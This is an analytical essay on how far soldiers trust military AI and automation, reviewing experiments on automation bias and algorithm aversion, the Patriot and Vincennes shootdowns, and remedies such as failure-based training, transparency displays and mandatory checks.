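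Scores that improve from cycle to cycle can be misleading too. Pfaff retells a story about the prehistoric Natufian people, who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and so hunted the largest ones. Each generation of gazelles was smaller, until the herd was no longer worth hunting. The hunters' results probably looked good for years. If a staff measures only how quickly it finds targets, its scores could likewise improve every week while the enemy learns to supply it with decoys.

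### Who acts when the system is wrong

In the invented case, the officer who manages the drones knows that the map was out of date, the intelligence section has seen the decoys, and only the developer can change how the software treats radio signals. If trust belongs to all of them, each may assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The equipment view avoids this by making the commander responsible, though the commander may be the last to hear about the problem.

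Pfaff leaves the question of accountability open. Commanders who must answer for everything they should have known may avoid systems they cannot fully understand, but if they answer only for what they could have known, an opaque machine can be used to excuse human failure. He recommends that designers mark the decisions where a person must intervene. He also recommends that operators, developers and institutional authorities regularly check together whether the system still reflects reality, but does not say which of them may switch it off.

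Armies have experience dividing work without dividing authority. The Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles, according to Pfaff, but the commander keeps the final authority to engage a target unless he delegates it. A division could treat AI similarly. The intelligence officer could have the power to withdraw the software's assessments, the developer could be required to announce every change to the model, and each company could be required to report errors the same day. The commander would still answer for the result, and for leaving any of those jobs unassigned.

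The captain has no time to score 13 criteria during an attack. The organisation has to turn its work on trust into a short instruction for the captain's company, such as an order not to rely on the software's truck labels after dusk, and give the captain the authority to ignore a flag without asking anyone.

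## Whether military personnel trust AI too much or too little

An order not to rely on the software's truck labels after dusk helps if soldiers would otherwise rely on them, but if they already doubt the software, it may lead them to ignore correct labels. A commander therefore needs to know whether soldiers tend to trust the software too much or too little. Researchers have only recently begun to test this with military participants, and their experiments show little sign that soldiers accept AI advice blindly. In one experiment with about 2,000 Israeli personnel, participants trusted targeting software less than they trusted human officers. However, the experiments measured different things, and none put anyone in danger.

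### The curve from 9,000 civilians

Much of this work builds on an experiment with civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

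After most answers, an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still going on. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, whichever description participants were given.

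The researchers also gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who knew a little about AI to follow it more than people who knew nothing or a great deal, because a little knowledge often makes people overconfident. The results roughly fit this prediction. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% at higher scores, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale.

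The drop among people with the most AI background is less certain than it looks. The 16% figure appears to be for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the data summary, the model's coefficients imply a chance of about 19%. On these figures, people with the most AI background followed the AI about as often as those with the least, and people in between followed it somewhat more.

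Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since good advice should lead people to correct wrong answers. Another analysis comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People who accepted advice without judging it would score roughly 50%, because the advice was right half the time.

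People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got all five practice aircraft right changed them 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The average participant got 2.65 right, about what guessing would produce (2.5). Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the apparent trust in this experiment may have been uncertainty about the aircraft.

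### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets were taking a required course in international relations, so they came from every field of study. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Public |
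|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it for a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it for an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed it for an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it for a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
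| "Algorithm aversion", share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians. The cadets treated an AI and a human analyst almost the same, but they were nearly twice as likely to change an answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. How well the adviser had been tested made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

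It makes sense to give more weight to an adviser that has passed extensive tests, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible only where such claims are true. A confident briefing from the software's vendor might affect them in the same way.

The paper's descriptive tables also give higher rates of changed answers, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, about double those in the main comparison. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The rounds without advice cannot account for it, because counting them all as unchanged would lower the cadets' rate only from 14% to about 12%. The lower figures may include only changes that followed wrong advice, which would roughly halve both rates, but this is a guess. The cadets changed their answers less often than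 the public in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail. Cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). This is fairly good evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias on this task, though it depends on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

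The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, and that whatever helped the cadets avoid following bad advice did not help them accept good advice.

Many of these were probably not rejections. The 516 rounds are about as many as the cadets would have had with an AI adviser at the easier level, and the AI was right in roughly half of them, or 258. The reported rate of 44.4% comes from 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten. But the same cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of the 229 rounds they had probably already given the right answer and the AI agreed. If so, the figure mainly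 counts rounds in which cadets kept a correct answer, and it is little evidence of aversion in either group.

### Whether training made the difference

Defense One (2026) credited West Point's teaching for the cadets' results. The academy had made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year, and Defense One wrote that this and other efforts "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

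The two groups differed in many other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before language models were widely known. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That may be true of identifying aircraft, but how people respond to an adviser called an AI could easily have changed over those years.

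The difference in practice scores is probably more important. The civilians got 52% right on a question with two possible answers, so as a group they were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice. The cadets usually knew the answer. The difference in mistakes remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't fully account for the difference in ability.

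There is also little sign that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. They scored much higher than the civilians for AI background, 0.41 against 0.25, but within the combined sample, after adjustment, that score did not predict who followed wrong advice. The earlier curve does not settle the question either. In Horowitz and Kahn's model it peaks at about 0.42, which would make the cadets the people most likely to follow an AI, but in their unadjusted averages it peaks near 0.22, well below the cadets' score. The two studies also calculate the score slightly differently. The cadets' lessons on AI may have helped, but general military training, the academy's selection of students or attention to the task could equally explain the result.

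To separate these causes, researchers would have to assign some cadets at random to AI lessons and test everyone afterwards.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The results from Israel concern a decision much closer to the captain's. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers closely replicated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a great deal of collateral damage.

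*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants showed an aversion to AI. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

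According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a page describing the project's plans, the researchers thought that personnel might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable. The result was closer to the second prediction.

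This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers approve whatever the software suggests. The sample is large, the participants belong to an armed force that has used such systems in war, and the screen resembled a real one. Legal scholars have often assumed that people who review targets suggested by AI approve them automatically, and Shereshevsky is right that these scholars have frequently had no data to support this.

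But the experiment compares trust in software with trust in people, and people may not deserve the trust they get. Participants could therefore trust the software less than they trust a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose human officers and the software each propose 100 strikes, and only 50 in each group are justified. If participants approve 70 of the officers' strikes and 60 of the software's, they are averse to the software in the study's sense, but they have still approved at least ten unjustified strikes that it proposed.

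Whether the participants' caution was a mistake also depends on how accurate the human analysts and the software were. An officer who knows that the analysts checked a target against other sources, but does not know what the software checked, has a sensible reason to treat the two differently. The gap disappeared when participants could see more of the information, which fits this explanation.

The findings also fit poorly with early press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets generated by software. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of the software reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, an individual officer's trust may matter less in war than the limits senior commanders set.

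### Australian simulations

Another project, in Australia, examined whether AI advice improves ethical choices on the battlefield. Previous research had used only surveys to measure how AI affects moral decisions, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. This project had participants decide whether to use lethal force in realistic simulations and recorded what they did.

The AI's input made no detectable difference to those decisions. The researchers note that most people in the field assume people will consider the information a decision-support system gives them, and suggest that this may not always be true.

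A result of no difference could mean that the participants ignored the AI, that they considered its output and found it confirmed what they had already decided, or that the effect was too small for the experiment to detect. The reason matters to the captain because soldiers who ignored the AI would also ignore a warning that the figure on the roof is a child, while those who reached the same decision on their own might still listen when it disagrees with them. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by having the AI contradict the obvious choice in some of the simulations and recording whether the participants looked at its output before they acted.

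Neither the Australian nor the Israeli results suggest that military personnel readily hand decisions about killing to a machine. However, the Israeli participants did respond to the software, approving fewer strikes when it was the source. A commander would have to deal with indifference to the software differently from distrust of it.

### What war-college officers said they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines more senior American officers. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare many of the country's future generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented examples whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

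The officers imagined a large war in which U.S. Army forces adopted a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. They each rated nine versions of it. The features that changed were:

- where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) and what it was for
- how precise it was and how much control a person kept
- how many civilians died, how many friendly troops it saved and how far it contributed to the mission
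- who regulated it and which other countries used it

The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology, 0.62 for the next level and 0.59 for the least precise. The highest and lowest averages equal about 3.8 and 3.4 on the original scale, so officers trusted even the least precise technology slightly more than they distrusted it. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when a person kept some control and when international rules applied.

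Lushenko argues that these findings contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The officers distinguished between good and bad systems in written descriptions, but they never had to accept or reject a recommendation, so the experiment could not show whether they would notice a bad one. The descriptions also included the outcome, such as the number of civilian deaths, which a real commander learns only after using the technology.

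The paper presents its results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, including decisions in a crisis, but its scenario doesn't cover such decisions because it begins after the war has started and the army has adopted the technology. An officer might trust an AI-enabled drone to find tanks but not trust a language model to advise the president on whether to mobilise. Lushenko thinks attitudes probably carry over between levels of command because senior officers are responsible for connecting those levels, but he did not test that.

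The results are more useful as a list of what senior officers want from AI, and other surveys have produced broadly similar results. Lushenko cites research in which senior British officers drew on largely the same considerations. Kahn and colleagues describe earlier work in which some military participants trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

Researchers have also surveyed Australian and Korean soldiers about their attitudes to AI. Lushenko notes in *Trust but Verify*, a shorter account of his experiment published by the Modern War Institute, that these studies are more descriptive than experimental and do not specifically address trust between people and machines. Such a survey can show that soldiers worry about a particular weapon, for example, but not how much less they would worry if the weapon were more accurate.

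### What might reconcile the findings

Separating attitudes from behaviour resolves some of the disagreement. Kahn and colleagues combined participants' answers to seven questions about AI into a trust score. Cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. After adjustment, the score did not predict mistakes. Ranes and colleagues similarly found that Army aviators' stated trust did not predict their use of automation.

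A single score also hides mixed attitudes toward AI. The cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI and more worried about it than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. For the statement that AI is dangerous, the difference was 36 points among cadets and 16 among civilians. For the statement that AI is generally more accurate than people, it was minus 7 among cadets and plus 27 among civilians. Someone who finds AI exciting but doubts its accuracy gets an average score, and may check its advice carefully.

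The stakes probably explain more of the difference between the American and Israeli results. A wrong answer about an aircraft had no consequences for the participants, while the Israeli personnel were deciding whether to approve a strike that could kill civilians. Higher stakes can make people look averse to a machine even if their opinion of it stays the same. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about 95% of targets and the software about 85%. If a wrongful strike and a missed enemy were equally harmful, the officer would act on anything more likely than not to be right and would approve targets from both. If a wrongful strike is nine times as harmful, the officer needs to be at least 90% sure, as in the earlier example of the flagged vehicles, and would approve only the analysts' targets.

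This is one reason to be careful about calling such behaviour a bias. Rejecting the software's riskiest recommendations is the right decision if the officer's two estimates are correct, and an error only if the software is better than the officer thinks.

Experience could raise or lower trust in AI. The people who were best at identifying aircraft took less advice from AI, which is sensible as long as they are better at it than the AI. Officers who have worked with human analysts for years know how those analysts reach their conclusions and whom to call with a question, but they may not know this about the software. None of these experiments compares new and experienced operators of the same military system, so it is unclear whether aversion to AI would fade with use.

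Time pressure is another plausible cause, but the evidence is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both how long participants had and how much of the aircraft they could see, so the increase could reflect haste, poor visibility, or both. Relying more on an adviser when the aircraft is hard to see may also be reasonable.

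The design of the decision may matter as much as any of these. Participants in the aircraft experiment rejected the AI's correction by keeping their first answer, and those in the Israeli experiment rejected the AI's recommendation by not approving a strike. In both, rejecting the AI was the more passive choice, which many people prefer for reasons unrelated to AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

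If the software instead acts unless somebody stops it, as the revised American targeting doctrine describes for some future systems, doing nothing means accepting its decision. The same officer might then appear to trust it too much. An army could test this cheaply by giving half of a group a button that approves each recommendation and the other half a button that cancels it, with the same targets and software for both.

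### Fatigue, combat and long use

No experiment described here tests how people treat a machine after weeks of using it. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. The adviser was wrong half the time, and participants learned whether they were right only in the practice rounds, so nobody could become complacent about a system with an excellent record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more errors of automation bias with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate may therefore be weak evidence of how they would treat software that had been right for a month.

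Kahn and colleagues also could not study errors of omission, such as when the captain misses an anti-tank team in the trees because the software failed to mark it. Participants could not change their answers in the rounds without advice, so the study could measure only whether people followed a wrong recommendation.

In combat, military personnel have trusted automated systems both too little and too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, at a time when the established practice was to default to the automatic settings. These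 cases don't show how often either error happens, but they show that both can happen under pressure that a survey cannot reproduce. None of the experiments here tests how lack of sleep would change the balance between the two errors.

The aircraft survey also left out the chain of command. Participants answered for themselves, with no colonel waiting for a decision and no procedure requiring them to follow the software. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams to measure how much such instructions matter. They also want to test non-commissioned officers, other services, and officers in the middle and later parts of their careers. In the captain's company, the person watching the screen may be a sergeant who has been awake for 30 hours, and neither the West Point cadets nor the war-college officers are a close substitute.

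## Whether training and explanation correct misplaced trust

An army whose soldiers trust a machine too much or too little can retrain them, change what the machine shows them, or make them pause and check its output before accepting it. Much of the argument about these remedies goes back to two air-defence disasters, and short accounts of both usually omit details that matter for training.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

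During the invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets. On 23 March 2003 they hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About a week later they hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. The three incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

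John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, took part in the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of what went wrong. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Engineers had taken the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which leave too little time for a person to control each engagement. The Army came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode, and over the following years it gave operators less training and assigned less experienced people to crews.

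Hawley writes that by 2003 the Army's position was that crews should trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry later criticised the training for "rote drills". Crews practised procedures until they could pass certification, but learned little about when the system was likely to be wrong. If Hawley is right, the Army taught crews to trust the system too much, and telling each operator to be more vigilant would not have corrected that.

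After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, which led to the second shootdown. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit the F/A-18. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Someone who thoroughly distrusted Patriot could have given the same order. The officer needed a working knowledge of what automatic mode would do when a launcher became ready.

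It is hard to say how far better training would have helped, because no better-trained crew faced the same tracks. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought its software. The part of Patriot that tells friend from foe had performed badly in training exercises before the war, and nobody fixed it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The laboratory's project began as a study of operators' alertness and ended by warning against blaming operators too much. According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the project's two main recommendations were to redesign the automation so that operators kept effective control and to re-examine how much expertise they needed.

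### What the Vincennes crew knew

People often describe the USS Vincennes disaster as the opposite error. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. In the account by Kahn and colleagues mentioned earlier, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft, which would make the disaster an example of algorithm aversion.

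The official inquiry does not support this version. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff points out that nobody had advertised the ship's Aegis system as able to identify types of aircraft, which people had to do. Aegis had correct data showing that the plane was climbing the whole time and sending only a transponder code of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. But most of this information never reached the captain, and the crew did not weigh it and reject it.

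Two sailors made mistaken reports. The first had left his equipment interrogating the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. He picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14 fighter. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the second began reporting that the plane was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own display. He later said of the people who gave him the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them". The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time, and he relied on what this officer told him.

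The misplaced trust was therefore mostly trust in colleagues. The closest thing to rejecting the machine is what the inquiry calls "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit the attack he expects. The investigators thought this might explain the second sailor's reports, but they also thought it possible that he had simply confused altitude with range. The chairman doubted that the mistaken altitude report settled the captain's decision, while the general in charge of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal.

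The US Department of Defense inquiry judged the ship's crew adequately trained, except for the officer coordinating air defence, who was inexperienced and had qualified only on the job. This removed a check on what the sailors reported. The case therefore gives only limited support to the idea that more training would have prevented the disaster. But crews may have had too little practice at handling surprise threats. According to *Machine Failing*, government auditors found that Aegis tests had allowed crews to work out the direction, timing and type of the threat in advance.

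Better displays might have helped more. In the 1970s an engineer had argued furiously for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his company left it out. In combat, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and do the subtraction themselves. A later reconstruction suggests another design fault, in which the system may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a different aircraft. Sailors asking about the airliner would then have got data on the other aircraft. This explanation is uncertain because the official inquiry had ruled out one kind of mix-up between track numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary promised psychological testing of Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

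### Practice with deliberate failures

Soldiers who have never seen a machine fail do not know what its failures look like, and ordinary use teaches them slowly. If the captain's flagging software is wrong in 2 of every 100 flags, a soldier who works through 50 flags has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors, so trainers have to plant some.

Hawley recommends giving operators "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system, so that they learn when to trust it and when to check it more closely. He bases this on 35 years of experience with Patriot and on research into expertise, not on a trial that compared crews trained in different ways. After 2003 the Army adopted part of this approach, adding incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and teaching operators how to question the system's identification of a track. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews still had similar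 incidents, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Hawley gives no figures, so the training may have made these incidents rarer, but his account suggests that rehearsing the failures of the last war prepares crews poorly for different ones.

Planted failures can also make soldiers trust a machine less than they should. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it did better than human judgement. If an instructor makes one in five of the software's flags wrong, when normally only one in 50 is, the soldiers need to know the real rate. They also need to practise through long stretches without errors, because that is when their attention will slip.

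General experience does not replace this kind of practice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which wrong recommendations from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In another study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss something that the automation had failed to report.

### Training with and without the machine

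People can catch a machine's mistakes only if they can do some of its job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators stop using a skill once it is automated, then have to take over when something has gone badly wrong, which is when they need the skill most. Hawley reports that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls lose basic proficiency. The obvious remedy is regular practice by hand, which is supported by the experiment on short periods of manual control that Lee and See cite.

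Unaided practice also shows the captain when to prefer a soldier's judgement to the software's. Suppose the software labels 80% of vehicles correctly at dusk. A sergeant who gets 90% right without it has good grounds for overruling it, and a new private who gets 60% right usually does not. If both have only worked with the software switched on, the captain cannot tell which of them is more accurate without it.

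Classroom teaching about the machine is less dependable. Aircrew often fail to apply in the aircraft what they learned about automation in class, a problem that Navy training researchers Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) describe as well documented in their review, *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*. They also quote a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to develop training that will "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". That goal is right only if soldiers trust the systems too little, and the Patriot crews had been through training that built trust.

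### Feedback on one's own errors

After the shootdown, several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, and the ship reported to its superiors that the plane had been descending at that height. The recordings show that it was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. If the crew had debriefed from memory, they would have confirmed each other's mistake.

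Soldiers therefore need feedback that compares their decisions on recorded data with the known right answers, and that counts their responses to correct and wrong flags separately. A sergeant who accepts nearly every flag and one who rejects nearly every flag could both have mediocre overall scores, even though they need opposite advice.

Feedback is also most useful when it identifies the step that failed, rather than offering general advice such as "Be more careful with the system." At a gunnery trial in Colorado, reviewers told one struggling crew that it had been slow both to identify and to engage targets.

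### The gunnery crews who worked by hand

That trial, at Fort Carson in 2020, is a good test of whether training leads soldiers to use automation. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside an armoured vehicle. They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles. Each of four crews then fired at targets in seven engagements, scored out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify.

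The crews did fairly well, with qualifying scores in 23 of the 28 engagements. Three crews scored 600 points or more out of 700, and the least experienced scored 299. Despite substantial training on the systems, the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who drove the robotic vehicle rated its trustworthiness 1.57 on average and its autonomous abilities 1.43. The gunners rated them 3.50 and 2.00.

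The soldiers may well have been right to limit their use of the automation. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults, and for safety reasons they could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues did not test whether the crews would have scored higher by using the automation more, so the trial is not evidence of algorithm aversion. It does show that hours of instruction can fail to persuade soldiers to use a machine they see working badly.

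The gunners also disliked the vehicle's self-driving function, which they had never used. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up this opinion from the drivers sitting with them. If so, when an instructor corrects one soldier's trust, the rest of the crew may undo the correction.

### Showing confidence and reasoning

Designers can try to correct trust during the task by showing more of what the machine is doing. Jessie Chen, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, and her colleagues developed the best-known scheme for this, the situation-awareness-based transparency model. Its first level covers the machine's actions and goals, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and how uncertain they are. For the captain's software, the first level might be a box labelled "launcher" around a vehicle. The second would add that the label depends on the long shape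 behind the cab. The third would add a confidence of 60% and a prediction that the vehicle will reach the village in four minutes.

Jovchevski and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system does not show its confidence in each recommendation. The bias also tends to be stronger when the system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. Other things being equal, a display that marks a vehicle and gives the evidence should therefore be safer than one that proposes a strike.

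Soldiers at Fort Carson gave another reason for transparency in their reviews of the trial. They said they had trouble trusting systems that went wrong, partly because they could not always see why. But every extra item on a screen takes attention. After visiting a mock-up of the Vincennes's control room, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended separating the crucial information from the rest. The word "ascending" beside the aircraft would probably have helped that crew more than a paragraph of reasoning.

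### Whether soldiers need explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design an AI system or investigate its faults, and he doubts that they matter much to the soldiers who use it. Many autonomous weapons now in service contain no AI to explain. Some shipboard guns that shoot down missiles, for instance, react mainly to an object's speed and heading. Wood thinks soldiers need to work in a close-knit team with the machine until they can predict what it will do and respond accordingly. He also warns that an explanation may make an AI look safer than it is.

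Hawley holds almost the opposite view, that operators often need deep knowledge of how a system works, including how its algorithms decide what to do, to intervene well. The second Patriot shootdown supports him, because the officer could have predicted the launch if he had understood how automatic mode treated a launcher at ready. Wood's gun crew also depends on this kind of knowledge. They can keep friendly aircraft off a dangerous path because they know that the gun reacts to speed and heading.

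The two are largely compatible if soldiers learn how the machine works before the fight and do not have to read its reasons during it. A unit that has learned in training that tarpaulins cause the flagging software to make mistakes does not need a written explanation for each truck. This works less well for an AI agent that drafts plans, because each plan is new and reading the agent's reasons may be the staff's best way to find a mistaken assumption.

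Wood's warning about false reassurance has some experimental support. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, even though it was no more accurate. The result shows that information about a machine can change how much people rely on it without making them better at spotting its errors, although a description of past testing is different from an explanation of a particular decision.

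A rise in reliance alone does not show that explanations work. Suppose software raises 80 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, and soldiers accept 70% of each. If explanations lead them to accept 80% of each, they accept eight more correct flags and two more wrong ones, but are no better at telling them apart. If they instead accept 72 of the correct flags and only six of the wrong ones, the explanations have improved their calibration. Anyone testing an explanation for the Army should therefore measure how often soldiers accept correct flags and how often they accept wrong ones.

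### Making people stop before they accept

In an experiment with pilots in a simulator, an automated checklist responded to an engine fire by telling them to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues use this result to argue for tools that slow people down to make them think critically about a recommendation before accepting it. They discuss "Reflection Machines" and "defeaters", a term from philosophy for considerations that undermine a reason for believing something. The experiment shows the danger of accepting recommendations uncritically, but it did not test either tool.

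Whether friction helps should depend on why the person went wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Requiring people to look at the evidence should help with the weak form. The Vincennes officer made a similar mistake with a human source, and checking the altitude on his own display before passing on a report would have taken him a second or two. Someone with the strong form has already looked and needs a reason to believe the evidence over the machine. Some Patriot operators may have been in this position, since Jovchevski and colleagues write that operators complied with the system's classification after noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

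Compulsory checks also take time. If the captain's company gets 40 flags an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, somebody spends 20 minutes of every hour on them. Soldiers under that pressure will probably learn to click through the checks. It would be more practical to require a check only before a strike, and to ask for something the soldier cannot answer without looking, such as which way the vehicle is facing. If people have only seconds for each target, whoever set that pace is at fault, and no on-screen prompt will correct the problem.

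### Restoring trust after a failure

In Guo and Yang's model, trust lost after a failure recovers only through further successes, and people who trusted the machine most take longest to return to their old level. With the values used earlier, where a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3, a soldier whose trust had reached 0.86 needs 18 more successes to recover from one failure, while a soldier at 0.50 needs three. A platoon that stops using its robot after a failure will not see the successes needed to restore its trust.

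Leaders can help soldiers regain trust in a machine faster by having them watch it repeat the task it failed, under the same conditions, before anyone depends on it again. They should do so only if someone has found and fixed the fault. If a robot still stalls in mud, soldiers are right to trust it less, and reassurance from their captain would make their judgement worse.

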